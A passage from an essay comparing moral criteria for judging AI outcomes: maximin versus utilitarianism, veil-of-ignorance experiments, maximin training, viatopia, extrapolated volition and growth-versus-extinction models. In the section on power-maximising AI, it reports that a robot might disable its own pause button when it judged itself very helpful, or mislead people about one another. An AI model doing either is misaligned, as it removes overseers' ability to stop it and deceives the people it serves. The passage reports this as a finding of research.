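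Rawls accepted that if the parties used probabilities at all, they should treat every position as equally likely, but he objected to probabilities that rest on no evidence. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using such probabilities. Suppose someone can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate is elected and one that pays $100 if she is not. Anyone who takes the first bet acts as if the candidate's chance of winning were at least a half. In the same way, a party who follows maximin acts as if she were almost certain to end up in the worst position, and Harsanyi saw no reason for such pessimism.

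The betting example shows that an observer can interpret a choice as implying a probability, but not that the chooser had good reason to believe it, or that one guess is enough to justify a lifelong arrangement to the people who lose from it. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement is moral rather than technical. Rawls designed his veil to express autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal chances express an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. If so, decision theory cannot settle which veil to use, because each philosopher built his moral ideal into his own version.

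Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that Rawls's conclusion fails even on his own terms: parties who cannot estimate their odds of being any particular person would still reject the principle, because it can work against the interests of every one of them. The earlier choice between a risky and a cautious AI policy shows how this might happen. Maximin applied to the final results favours the cautious policy, although the risky policy's coin flip offers better prospects in both regions. A Rawlsian can avoid this by comparing people's prospects before the coin lands. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply more generally that Gustafsson's models assume a group should choose as a rational individual would, which is what utilitarians need to prove.

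### The patient, the student and the penny

Harsanyi also objected to what maximin implies in particular cases. In one, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. The drug would restore the first to full health but would give the second, who has terminal cancer, only a few more months. Maximin requires treating the second because he is worse off. In another case, a very expensive treatment would slightly improve the life of one person with a severe intellectual disability, but paying for it would deprive many gifted students of higher education. Maximin requires the treatment no matter how many students lose out or how much their education matters to them.

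Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant for doctors and their patients. Harsanyi pointed out in a postscript that such cases are easy to enlarge, as when a health ministry must decide whether hundreds of thousands of patients who would benefit greatly should come before hundreds of thousands who would benefit little. He asked at what number of people moral principles were supposed to change. Rawls's reply gives no such number, and size alone is an unconvincing reason to switch principles.

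The restriction to primary goods gives Rawls a better defence. Health is not on his list of social primary goods, and he developed his theory for citizens within the normal range of abilities, so the difference principle does not require the ministry to spend everything on the sickest. But these limits also mean that the principle does not address some of the people who most need help. Sen objected in 1979 that it would give a disabled person nothing extra for his disability.

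Rawls also considered the complaint that a gain of a billion dollars for the rich should not depend on whether the poor gain or lose a penny. He replied that the principle was not meant for such abstract possibilities, because real economies do not offer these choices. A government that can tax could allow the billion-dollar gain and transfer two pennies to the poor. Advanced AI could weaken this reply. If the owners of AI systems became powerful enough to escape taxation, a government might have to decide whether to allow a vast gain for them that came with a small loss for everyone else. A defender of maximin would then have to refuse the gain.

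### Worst-off people and worst results

Harsanyi begins his argument against maximin with the example of someone in New York who has two job offers, a dull one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Since death is the worst possible result, a person who followed maximin would stay in New York however small the risk. Harsanyi adds that such a person could never cross a street, for the same reason.

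This example concerns the possible results for one person, whereas the pneumonia example concerns two people. Rawls called the maximin criterion of equity and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things" and gave reasons for the criterion that did not depend on the rule. They are easy to confuse because a party behind the veil has to think of other people's lives as possible results for herself.

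Suppose a government must decide whether to launch or delay a powerful AI system, and experts agree that a launch has a 1% chance of failing.

| Choice | What happens | Owners | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | System works (99%) | 60 | 40 |
| Launch | System fails (1%) | 1 | 1 |
| Delay | Certain | 80 | 10 |

Suppose one assessor applies maximin to people but uses ordinary probabilities. She compares the expected welfare of the worst-off, which is 39.6 for a launch and 10 for a delay, so she launches. Another assessor applies maximin to results and measures each result by total welfare. The worst case is 2 for a launch and 90 for a delay, so he delays. His choice shows no special concern for workers, who do far worse under it unless the system fails. A demand to rule out human extinction, whatever else must be given up, is also about results, and someone who cares nothing for equality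 can make it.

Rawls's three conditions help to show when caution is reasonable. Two of them plausibly hold for advanced AI, since experts dispute the odds of a catastrophe and extinction is intolerable. The third, that the cautious option guarantees a good enough minimum, is doubtful when delay is the cautious option and a person has a fatal disease that AI might help to cure. Maximin also gives no guidance if every option carries some chance of the same disaster. If delay left humanity exposed to a pandemic that could kill everyone, launching and delaying could both end in extinction, and an assessor would need probabilities to choose between them.

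### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what rational parties would choose, and researchers have tested what ordinary people choose. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants, of whom 2,101 remained after exclusions. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. The four fields had different numbers of trees, so some players had a much better start than others. The other three players were bots, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people.

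Each participant chose one of two principles for the assistant. It would either collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the richest fields, or collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and the others chose afterwards. Participants expected a bonus that grew with their own harvest, but the researchers eventually paid everyone in the first study the maximum, £1.50.

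| Study | Participants | What was distinctive | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written version of the game | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat, planned in advance | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

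An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. If half of the informed participants had chosen that principle, about 72% of those behind the veil would have. The two large studies give the more reliable estimates. The first study's ratio of 9.3 has a very wide interval, and the fourth study's result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

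Weidinger and colleagues then put each participant in a new, randomly chosen field and asked for a second choice. Among participants who now stood to lose by keeping their original principle, those who had chosen it behind the veil were more likely to keep it in the first three studies, with odds ratios of 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3. In the second study, 66% of veiled participants who had chosen to help the worst-off kept that principle against their own interest, compared with 30% of informed participants. The veil did not make participants more likely to keep the maximising principle, which 29% of veiled and 33% of informed participants kept against their own interest. The fourth and fifth studies found no significant difference in how often people kept their original choice.

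If people behind a veil help the worst-off only to insure themselves, their attitudes to risk should predict their choices. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation, while mentioning fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2%. Political orientation explained 2.5% on a liberal–conservative scale and 1.0% on a left–right scale. When participants knew that the other players were bots, mentioning fairness explained 29.8% and attitudes to risk explained 8.9%.

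These figures make it unlikely that politics or a general dislike of risk drove the choices, but they overstate the evidence that fairness did. Participants explained their choices afterward, and anyone who has just decided to help the most disadvantaged player is likely to call that decision fair. The comparison also favored fairness, because the risk questionnaire measured general attitudes while the fairness measure came from comments on the choice itself.

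The experiment also does not reproduce the conditions in Rawls's argument. The computer assigned the four fields at random, so a participant could reasonably assume a one in four chance of each, as in Harsanyi's version of the veil. The worst possible result was a smaller bonus. Many participants still chose to help the worst-off, which counts against Harsanyi's account as a prediction of behaviour, but they can't have done so for Rawls's reasons, that the odds are unknown and the losses unbearable.

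The choices also don't show that participants favoured maximin in particular. The priority view also recommends helping disadvantaged players if it gives them enough extra weight, and participants were offered only one alternative. In earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and colleagues, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, people favoured mixed principles that guarantee a minimum and maximise the average above it. The fifth study is another reason for caution, because the effect disappeared when participants saw only the resulting harvests and not descriptions of the principles.

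A designer could use such results as evidence that people will accept a principle and stay loyal to it when it puts them at a disadvantage, which matters for a system that serves people with conflicting interests. But the first three studies recruited UK residents from a paid survey site, and they cannot consent on behalf of everyone an AI system affects. Weidinger and colleagues say that such evidence can inform a moral debate without settling it. Rawls's parties were hypothetical, and he made no claim about how real people would behave in their place.

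### AI as part of the basic structure

A harvesting game is a small-scale allocation, and Rawls excluded such allocations from the difference principle. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the principle does apply to many real AI systems because they have become part of the basic structure of society. Courts use them to decide on bail and parole, governments to decide who receives welfare or public housing, and banks to decide who gets a loan.

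Gabriel gives two reasons why principles of justice apply to these uses. The first is that many separate transactions, each acceptable in itself, can gradually produce inequalities so large that poorer people have to accept whatever terms the rich offer. Institutions have to correct this drift, and AI systems that allocate credit and benefits now do part of that work. These systems can also make the drift worse. For example, a lender that labels someone a risk and charges her more increases the chance that she will default. The second reason is that such decisions profoundly affect people's lives.

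From this he derives four requirements:

- Developers and institutions must be able to justify a system publicly, in terms that people with different moral beliefs can accept. This means testing it first and explaining its performance in non-technical language.
- The system must respect basic liberties, which may now include protection from invasive surveillance and manipulation.
- It must support fair equality of opportunity, which can mean correcting for disadvantages in society and not only removing bias from the software.
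- It must do as much as possible for the least advantaged.

Improving on the status quo is not enough to meet the last requirement. Suppose a benefits agency is choosing between two new systems. The first would raise its poorest claimants by 1 point and everyone else by 30, and the second would raise the poorest by 2 and everyone else by 5. Both would leave everybody better off, but the second is better by Gabriel's full standard. He also denies that companies may build whatever they like as long as governments redistribute the profits later. Rawls counted the social bases of self-respect among the primary goods, and a cash transfer cannot fully restore the standing of a claimant whom a fraud-detection system has treated as a suspect.

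How far this argument reaches depends on what belongs to the basic structure. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes how some philosophers include only legally coercive institutions, while others consider how deeply an institution affects people's lives. The narrower view covers a court's parole software but not a private bank's credit model. Gabriel is unsure whether search engines and recommendation systems belong to the basic structure, though he thinks they must at least be compatible with just institutions. The Prindle Institute (2026) starts from the same Rawlsian idea but considers the more pessimistic possibility that some unfairness is inherent in the way algorithms work. In practice, developers also often lack the information about long-term welfare that the difference principle requires, as *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) notes.

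### When separate decisions add up badly

Even if every institution that uses AI adopted the difference principle, applying it to each system separately could harm the worst-off. Suppose a lending system and a hiring system affect the same two people, Dana and Eli. Each institution must choose between an unequal design and an equal one. The numbers are benefits, which add up across the two systems.

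| Design | Dana | Eli | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, unequal | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Lending, equal | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| Hiring, unequal | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Hiring, equal | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| Both unequal | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| Both equal | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under maximin, the bank and the employer each choose the equal design because its minimum is 3 instead of 2. Dana and Eli end up with 6 each. If both institutions had chosen the unequal design, each person would have had 10.

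The example works because Dana does badly in one system and Eli in the other. If Dana came last in both, under every available design, then choosing the best design for her each time would also give her the highest possible total, and the separate decisions would produce the right overall result. How often maximin fails in this way therefore depends on whether the same people lose repeatedly. They often do, since a poor credit record can also hurt someone's chances of getting a job or a flat, so the failure is less likely than the table suggests. But institutions can't assume this without looking at one another's decisions.

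*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to a paper by Ulrik Franke on this problem, likewise argues that applying the principle locally is not enough to make society fair. The difficulty extends beyond maximin. In *Fairness and Aggregation*, Paseau and Saunders (2015) show that two distributions can each be fair in isolation but unfair together, and that the unfairness of two distributions can cancel out.

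This gives Rawls a better answer to Harsanyi's question about scale than the one Rawls himself offered. The difference principle applies to the basic structure because people's total shares can be seen only at that level, not because the number of people passes some threshold. But this answer does not defend maximin against the enlarged medical example, because a health ministry can see the total and, under maximin, would still put small benefits before large ones.

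### Training a model for its worst-served group

Machine-learning researchers have also built maximin into training. A model normally learns by reducing its average *loss*, a number that measures its errors, across all the training examples. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes an alternative in which the developer divides people into k groups, calculates the average loss for each, and looks for the model that makes the largest of these averages as small as possible:

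minimise max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ)

Suppose 90% of users belong to group 1 and 10% to group 2. Model P has a loss of 0.10 for group 1 and 0.50 for group 2, while model Q has losses of 0.20 and 0.25. Ordinary training selects P because its average loss is 0.14, compared with 0.205 for Q. The maximin rule selects Q because its worst-served group has a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.50 for P.

The rule is Rawlsian between groups but utilitarian within them. Group 2's average loss of 0.25 under Q could mean that half its members have a loss of 0 and the other half 0.50, so the choice of groups can hide the people the model serves worst. Treating each person as a separate group would avoid this, but then one mislabelled example could dominate training.

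Chakraborty and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Developers often combine many people's ratings of a model's answers into a single measure of quality, which can give too little weight to a minority's preferences. The researchers instead grouped raters with similar preferences, learned a separate measure for each group, and trained the model to raise the score of the least satisfied group. They reported gains for the minority without a loss for the majority.

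A developer can always satisfy a rule that requires equal error rates by making the model worse for the group it serves well. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) argues that it is unreasonable to impose this kind of fairness on groups who would all reject it. Unlike such a rule, maximin never favours the worsened model over the original, but it does rank the two equally. Losses of 0.10 and 0.50 tie with losses of 0.50 and 0.50, because the worst-served group does equally badly in both. A developer needs leximin to break the tie in favour of the original.

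Harsanyi's objection applies especially to these systems. Suppose group 2 speaks a language with so little written text that extra effort can reduce its loss only from 0.50 to 0.49. Under the training rule, that reduction would count as an improvement even if it raised group 1's loss from 0.10 to 0.48. If a model is trained on satisfaction scores, the least satisfied group may also be the one that wants help with fraud or harassment. Rawls's theory excludes that group's complaint because it secures everyone's liberties first and then compares shares of primary goods. A developer who uses only the maximin formula has to add such limits separately.

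## The case for not fixing a final criterion

Aggregate welfare can favour giving everything to super-beneficiaries, rights can block a change that would benefit everyone, and maximin can reject a vast gain for others because the worst-off would lose a penny. Anyone who finds these results hard to accept may doubt that we should build a single ranking of end states into a technology powerful enough to make it permanent. Several writers have proposed ways to judge or steer the outcomes of AI without first deciding what the best world would be.

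### Directions that different views share

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* how the arrival of superintelligence should change people's views on policy, whatever those views were before. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities and could replace almost all human labour. Suppose someone thinks states should give emphasis X to economic equality today, and let Y be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. That person should then favour an emphasis of f_Y(X), where f is a fairly simple function that works for many starting views. The paper calls this a "vector field", after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Here each point is a moral position, and its arrow shows which way to move.

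Suppose f adds 2 to each ideology's position on a ten-point scale. A libertarian moves from 1 to 3 and a socialist from 6 to 8. They agree on the direction but remain five points apart, so the method can justify a change of policy without settling how far the change should go. If every ideology needed its own shift, f would be no more than a lookup table. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the shifts have enough in common to support a list of desirable features under the headings of efficiency, allocation, population and process.

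One item under efficiency is "conditional stabilization", which means that if only drastic measures such as intensive global surveillance could prevent a catastrophe, somebody should be able to take them in time. Superintelligence might, for example, lead to a weapon that is cheap to build and could destroy humanity. Utilitarians and people who simply want to survive both have reason to want that option. An absolute defender of rights may not, so this recommendation does not apply to every starting point.

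On allocation, they propose "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. Under this principle, values that meet little opposition except over cost should get at least a tiny share of resources once that is enough to satisfy them. World output would have to grow 50 to 75 times for 5% of it to pay everyone $40,000 a year. In an extremely rich world, it might matter little whether a wealthy state gave away 0.1% or 10% of its income, but a great deal whether it gave 0.1% or nothing. Strict believers in the total view would still object, as they would to Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

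The population heading includes coordinated decisions about which beings to create. This again raises the problem of a digital majority, because digital minds with votes could gain more by copying themselves. If a democracy limited neither their votes nor their copying, power would go to whoever could afford the most copies. One way to limit votes is to split the original's vote with each copy, so that copying never increases their combined vote.

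A good process should let institutions adapt their norms. For example, consent makes many otherwise wrongful acts permissible, but it would offer little protection against a "super-persuader", an AI system able to talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser or an AI guardian approved the deal. Defenders of rights have a particular reason to accept this change, because their theory relies so heavily on consent.

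The approach is meant to be "somewhat neutral" between common moral views and the private interests of influential actors. It takes account of people without influence mainly through the values of those who have it. For example, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of extinction, so anyone who accepts norms of fairness should want her to share the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude directions that nobody would want everyone to follow. If superintelligence gave two rivals more reason to attack each other, "attack each other more" would still be excluded. This filter is sensible, but a rival who expected to win might reject it.

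### A state on the way to somewhere better

In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill proposes a kind of society to aim for in the meantime. He defines *viatopia* as a stage at which society is on course for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The word was already in use, for instance in Arel's *Viatopia and Buy-In* (2025). MacAskill compares the idea to lost travellers who don't yet know where to go and climb to higher ground to see more.

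MacAskill contrasts it with utopianism, which picks an ideal end state and aims for it. Many past utopias look dystopian today, and he expects later generations to think the same of any designed now. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and Kevin Kelly "protopianism". He sees much merit in this piecemeal approach but doubts that it is enough when many huge problems arrive together. The approach also gives no guidance on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

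He describes viatopia by extending Rawls's primary goods to whole societies. Material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe would help a society whatever it wanted to become. A society also needs to be able to choose its direction, so he adds keeping options open, people who reflect on their values, debate in which better arguments win over time, and enough stability to protect these conditions.

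The footnoted version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. An outcome includes its whole history, so an assessor can hold that a dictator's benevolent plan never leads to a near-best outcome.

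If extinction has a value of zero, a society with a 50% chance of a best feasible outcome and a 50% chance of extinction meets this definition, while a society certain to achieve 45% of the best feasible value does not. Few people would describe the first society as on track. For those who doubt that value can be measured on such a scale, MacAskill offers another version. It requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one, so it excludes the first society.

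Both versions need some criterion to identify near-best outcomes. A society that permanently banned digital minds could be a viatopia on a person-affecting view, but on the total view it might have lost most of the possible value. MacAskill's list of societal goods is less sensitive to the choice of criterion, since abundance and safety are useful on almost any view.

### Predicting what humanity would want

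In a viatopia, people do the reflecting themselves, whereas *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an AI system predict where their reflection would lead. In the paper's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense he wants box B. The system would work out what all of humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes coincided.

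The system would track three sources of doubt. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, *muddle* is how much they contradict one another, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could block a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement would not mean a majority vote. The system would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If it found an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecake, but perhaps not encouraging them to fill their lives with it. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the system should ask a programmer, suspend its work or shut down safely.

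According to the discussion forum LessWrong, the converging wishes would then generate the AI system's utility function, so Yudkowsky postpones the final ranking rather than doing without one. The ranking also depends on choices made at the start. Humans supply the wishes, so animals and digital minds count only as far as humans would want them to. The same person might also end up wanting different things if taught by monks rather than economists. Yudkowsky would leave options open where people's wishes diverge. This is cautious, but it gives no guidance when every available action closes off some option.

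### Weighting rival criteria by credence

An assessor who cannot decide between criteria can instead treat her indecision as moral uncertainty. She gives each criterion a *credence*, her degree of confidence that it is correct, and ranks outcomes by

credence₁ × score₁ + credence₂ × score₂ + …

Weighting each criterion's score by one's credence in that criterion resembles how people choose under ordinary uncertainty, but the scores need a common scale. Suppose an assessor has a credence of one half in aggregate welfare and one half in maximin. In futures A, B and C, the sums of welfare are 123, 82 and 54, and the minimums are 3, 12 and 16. She could use these numbers directly, or rescale each criterion so that its worst available future scores 0 and its best scores 1.

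| Scale | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum and minimum | **63** | 47 | 35 |
| Each criterion rescaled across A, B and C | 0.50 | **0.55** | 0.50 |
| Each rescaled after adding a future with zero welfare for everyone | 0.59 | 0.71 | **0.72** |

Her credences are the same in every row, but each row has a different winner. Raw scores favour A because sums are larger than minimums. When the two criteria are rescaled to an equal range, B wins as a compromise that neither ranks first. Adding a future that both criteria rank last then puts C ahead of B, although nobody would choose that future. An assessor who uses this method for AI policy would therefore have to decide whether to include extinction among the options before comparing the others.

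Side constraints make the problem worse. If one theory treats violating a constraint as infinitely bad, avoiding violations outweighs everything else, even if the assessor has only 1% credence in that theory. The assessor can prevent this only by capping the penalty, which misrepresents the theory.

A "moral parliament", which Bostrom and colleagues mention, avoids the common scale. Each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates bargain over policy. Delegates for aggregate welfare might give up a small share of resources to guarantee everyone an income, in return for support on other issues, so a parliament could favour epsilon-magnanimity. But its decisions would depend on the voting rules and on which theories were represented, and a person unsure about ethics has no obvious reason to be more confident about these.

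### Power to pursue any end

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI system that never tries to learn what people want. It estimates how many different goals each person could achieve and tries to increase that number, while limiting inequality between people. For each possible goal, it estimates the probability V that the person would reach it if she tried, given her knowledge, her mistakes and other people's behaviour. With the settings they used in their experiment, her power is

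W = log₂(V₁² + V₂² + … + Vₖ²)

Someone who is sure to reach whichever of two goals she picks has 1 bit of power, and someone with eight such goals has 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliability, so four goals, each of which she would reach half the time, add up to only 4 × ¼ = 1, which is 0 bits. Because no probability can exceed 1, a being with enormously intense feelings gets no extra weight.

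To combine people's power at a given moment, the system minimises the sum of 2^(−W) across everyone. For a person with k certain options, this term is 1/k. Reducing someone from two options to one adds ½ to the sum. Raising one other person from two options to any larger number subtracts less than ½, so the system will not trade the first person's choice for the second person's gain. Heitzig and Potham present this as protecting a person's last binary choice.

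The protection fails when several people gain. If two others go from two options to eight, each subtracts ⅜, and their total of ¾ outweighs the loss. A stronger aversion to inequality raises the number of beneficiaries needed but doesn't remove the problem. With 2^(−10W), large enough gains in options for just over 1,000 people could still outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. In a large population, this is a priority view applied to power, and it gives nobody an absolute right.

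The researchers tested the idea in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated human from a goal the robot did not know about. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. This shows that a system can be helpful without guessing someone's goal, but the test included only one human, so it did not examine how the system would share power. But their analysis of other situations found that a robot might disable its own pause button if it considered itself very helpful, or mislead people about one another when false beliefs would help them achieve more.

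Counting goals also gives every goal equal weight. A person who can choose among eight breakfast cereals but cannot vote may have more measured power than one who can vote but has only one cereal. To correct this, designers would have to decide which goals matter more, but the method was attractive because it avoided that decision.

### Scores with floors

Some researchers prefer to measure how people's lives go in several dimensions at once. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) measure physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They weight each dimension, add up the results, and divide the change in the total by the resources invested to get a "Return on Flourishing".

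Since a single total can hide a serious loss, they would normally approve an AI project only if it meets five conditions:

- The return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- No important dimension falls below an agreed threshold.
- No substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds under other reasonable weights, measures and time horizons.
- No feasible alternative design does better.

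In one hypothetical case, a company introduces generative AI across about 2,000 roles. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under the five conditions, the company would have to redesign the project, for example by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through higher pay.

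Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, calls this kind of rule "constrained pluralism". It lets people trade one dimension against another above certain floors, but restricts such trades below them. Some floors protect health and material security, while others protect agency, for example through freedom from manipulation and a right to appeal to a human. Other floors guard against severe harm to minorities and ecological damage that money cannot repair.

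A floor rejects any outcome that scores too low on one dimension, while a formula that penalises low scores can still let a high score make up for a low one. Ruan and colleagues describe a benchmark of 28 AI models that combines seven dimensions with a geometric mean so that strength in one does not conceal weakness in another. But with two dimensions, scores of 20 and 80 have the same geometric mean as scores of 40 and 40. A floor of 30 on each dimension would reject the first pair.

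The level of the floor can decide whether a tool passes. Suppose an AI tool raises five dimensions by 4 points each and lowers relational well-being from 50 to 40. With equal weights, average flourishing rises by about 1.7 points. The tool passes if the floor for relational well-being is 35 but fails if it is 45. Ruan and colleagues have not yet calibrated their weights or tested the method in a field trial. They also suggest an objective for AI systems that adds flourishing to profit or output, each with its own weight. That objective has no floors, so a system maximising it could push a dimension below its floor in exchange for gains elsewhere. People would have to apply the floors separately, as the five conditions assume.

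Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, warn that an AI system designed to promote flourishing can become paternalistic if it contains hidden beliefs about how to live. They want users and communities to decide what flourishing means for them. This lets people weigh the criteria for a good outcome differently, but it does not settle what happens when one community's choices harm another.

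### Agreeing on the method

The critic objects that, under all these proposals, an assessor who gives up ranking end states still has to choose starting points, voters, weights or floors, and that these choices reintroduce a final criterion. Digital minds are a severe test of the proposals. Yudkowsky counts only humans' wishes. Heitzig and Potham leave open who counts as human. Ruan begins with people and the planet and would revise that list given credible evidence that AI systems could have welfare. Bostrom and colleagues want to prevent the mistreatment of sentient digital minds but leave their voting rights unsettled. If digital minds came to outnumber humans by a million to one, the decision whether to include them could matter more than everything else in the method.

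Defenders can accept this and reply that people will agree on a method more easily than on an ideal world. Ruan and colleagues cite international research in which people in nearly every culture studied valued health, relationships, meaning and financial security. This supports putting these dimensions on a list, but it does not show how much income people would give up for closer friendships, or where they would set a minimum.

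Wealth could also make agreement easier. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals. She allows factory farming while her society is poor, but once the society is rich enough, even her slight concern leads her to discourage the practice. People who disagree strongly about how much animals matter could then support the same policy. Agreement may also be easier while nobody knows who will build superintelligence, because most people then have reason to insure themselves by agreeing to share the gains, much as they would behind a veil of ignorance. That reason weakens as the likely winners become clear.

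A commenter on Forethought's newsletter argued that if "we" could hold a productive discussion about where to go, we would already have done so. The commenter may be overestimating how much agreement the method needs. Nozick's "meta-utopia", which MacAskill cites as one possible viatopia, lets communities pursue different ideals as long as they do not impose them on others and people are free to leave. Its members can keep disagreeing about the good life, but they must agree on who is free to leave, including whether a digital mind may leave the company that runs it.

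The reply is most convincing for minimum incomes and other protections that a rich society could provide at little cost to anyone. It is much weaker when people can foresee which side a rule will favour. Someone who wants humans to keep control will oppose votes for digital minds for the same reason she opposes a future run by them, so treating the question as one of method does not make it easier to settle. Delay can also do harm, since people with fatal diseases may die during a long period of reflection.

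## Does the choice of criterion change the verdict?

If every plausible criterion ranked the futures of AI in the same order, an assessor could use any criterion. Three common criteria come close to this in one large set of test cases. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios in which two parties each choose between two actions. In one scenario, two rival states each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. The paper scored the four possible outcomes of each scenario by the sum of the two payoffs, the smaller payoff, and the Nash product (the product of each party's gain over its lowest payoff, a baseline used because some payoffs are negative). The three scores picked the same best outcome in 90% of scenarios and differed only in those with the structure of the game Chicken.

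### Why the games produce agreement

The scenario about autonomous weapons is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each state does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both press ahead than if both hold back. In Chicken, each player's worst outcome is that both press ahead, so a player who expects the other to press ahead does better by giving way. The payoffs below are invented to fit these patterns.

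| Game | Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both hold back | 6, 6 | **12** | **6** | **36** |
| | One presses ahead | 8, 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| | Both press ahead | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Chicken | Both hold back | 5, 5 | **10** | **5** | **25** |
| | One presses ahead | 8, 2 | **10** | 2 | 16 |
| | Both press ahead | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equal outcome also has the largest total, so equality and total welfare don't conflict. In Chicken, the player who presses ahead can gain exactly as much as the other loses. The two outcomes then have the same sum, but the equal one has a higher minimum and product. The three scores don't conflict in the benchmark's other four games. In three of them, the same outcome is best for both players. In the fourth, Battle of the Sexes, the two best outcomes are mirror images,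 such as 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, so they tie on sum, minimum and product.

This agreement depends on how the researchers built the games. Every game is symmetric, so neither player has more to gain than the other. In futures A, B and C, group 1 could gain far more than group 3, and the three formulas gave three different winners. The criteria can also disagree in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. If pressing ahead alone gives one player 10 and the other 0, while holding back together gives each 3, the unequal outcome has the higher sum but leaves the worse-off player with less. The benchmark's payoffs, which a language model wrote, include no such case. They also cover only two players, so the score leaves out the people whom the autonomous weapons might kill.

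Even here, the choice of criterion affects the results somewhat. Chicken accounts for 379 of the scenarios, so disagreement in 10% of all scenarios amounts to disagreement in about 40% of Chicken games. Cobben and colleagues report only results based on the sum, and by that measure a model often succeeds when one side gives way. They report success in 77% of Chicken games and 47% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. The figure for Chicken would probably be lower if they had scored outcomes by the minimum.

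### Growth against the risk of extinction

Larger disagreements appear when an assessor must weigh a better life for everyone against the possibility that everyone dies. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who decides how many years, T, to run an advanced AI system. Running it makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). It also carries a yearly extinction risk of δ, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume c for ever. The planner maximises

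e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c)

where N is the number of people, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and u(c) is the utility one person gets from consuming c in a year. Death has a utility of zero.

The stopping rule comes from comparing the cost and the benefit of running the system slightly longer:

1. The extra risk costs each person δ × u(c), because with probability δ they lose everything.
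2. The extra growth raises consumption by g × c. Each unit of that is worth u′(c), the utility of a little more consumption, so the benefit is g × c × u′(c).
3. Both amounts apply to all N people for ever, so N/ρ multiplies both and cancels out.
4. The planner stops when the cost equals the benefit, which gives v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

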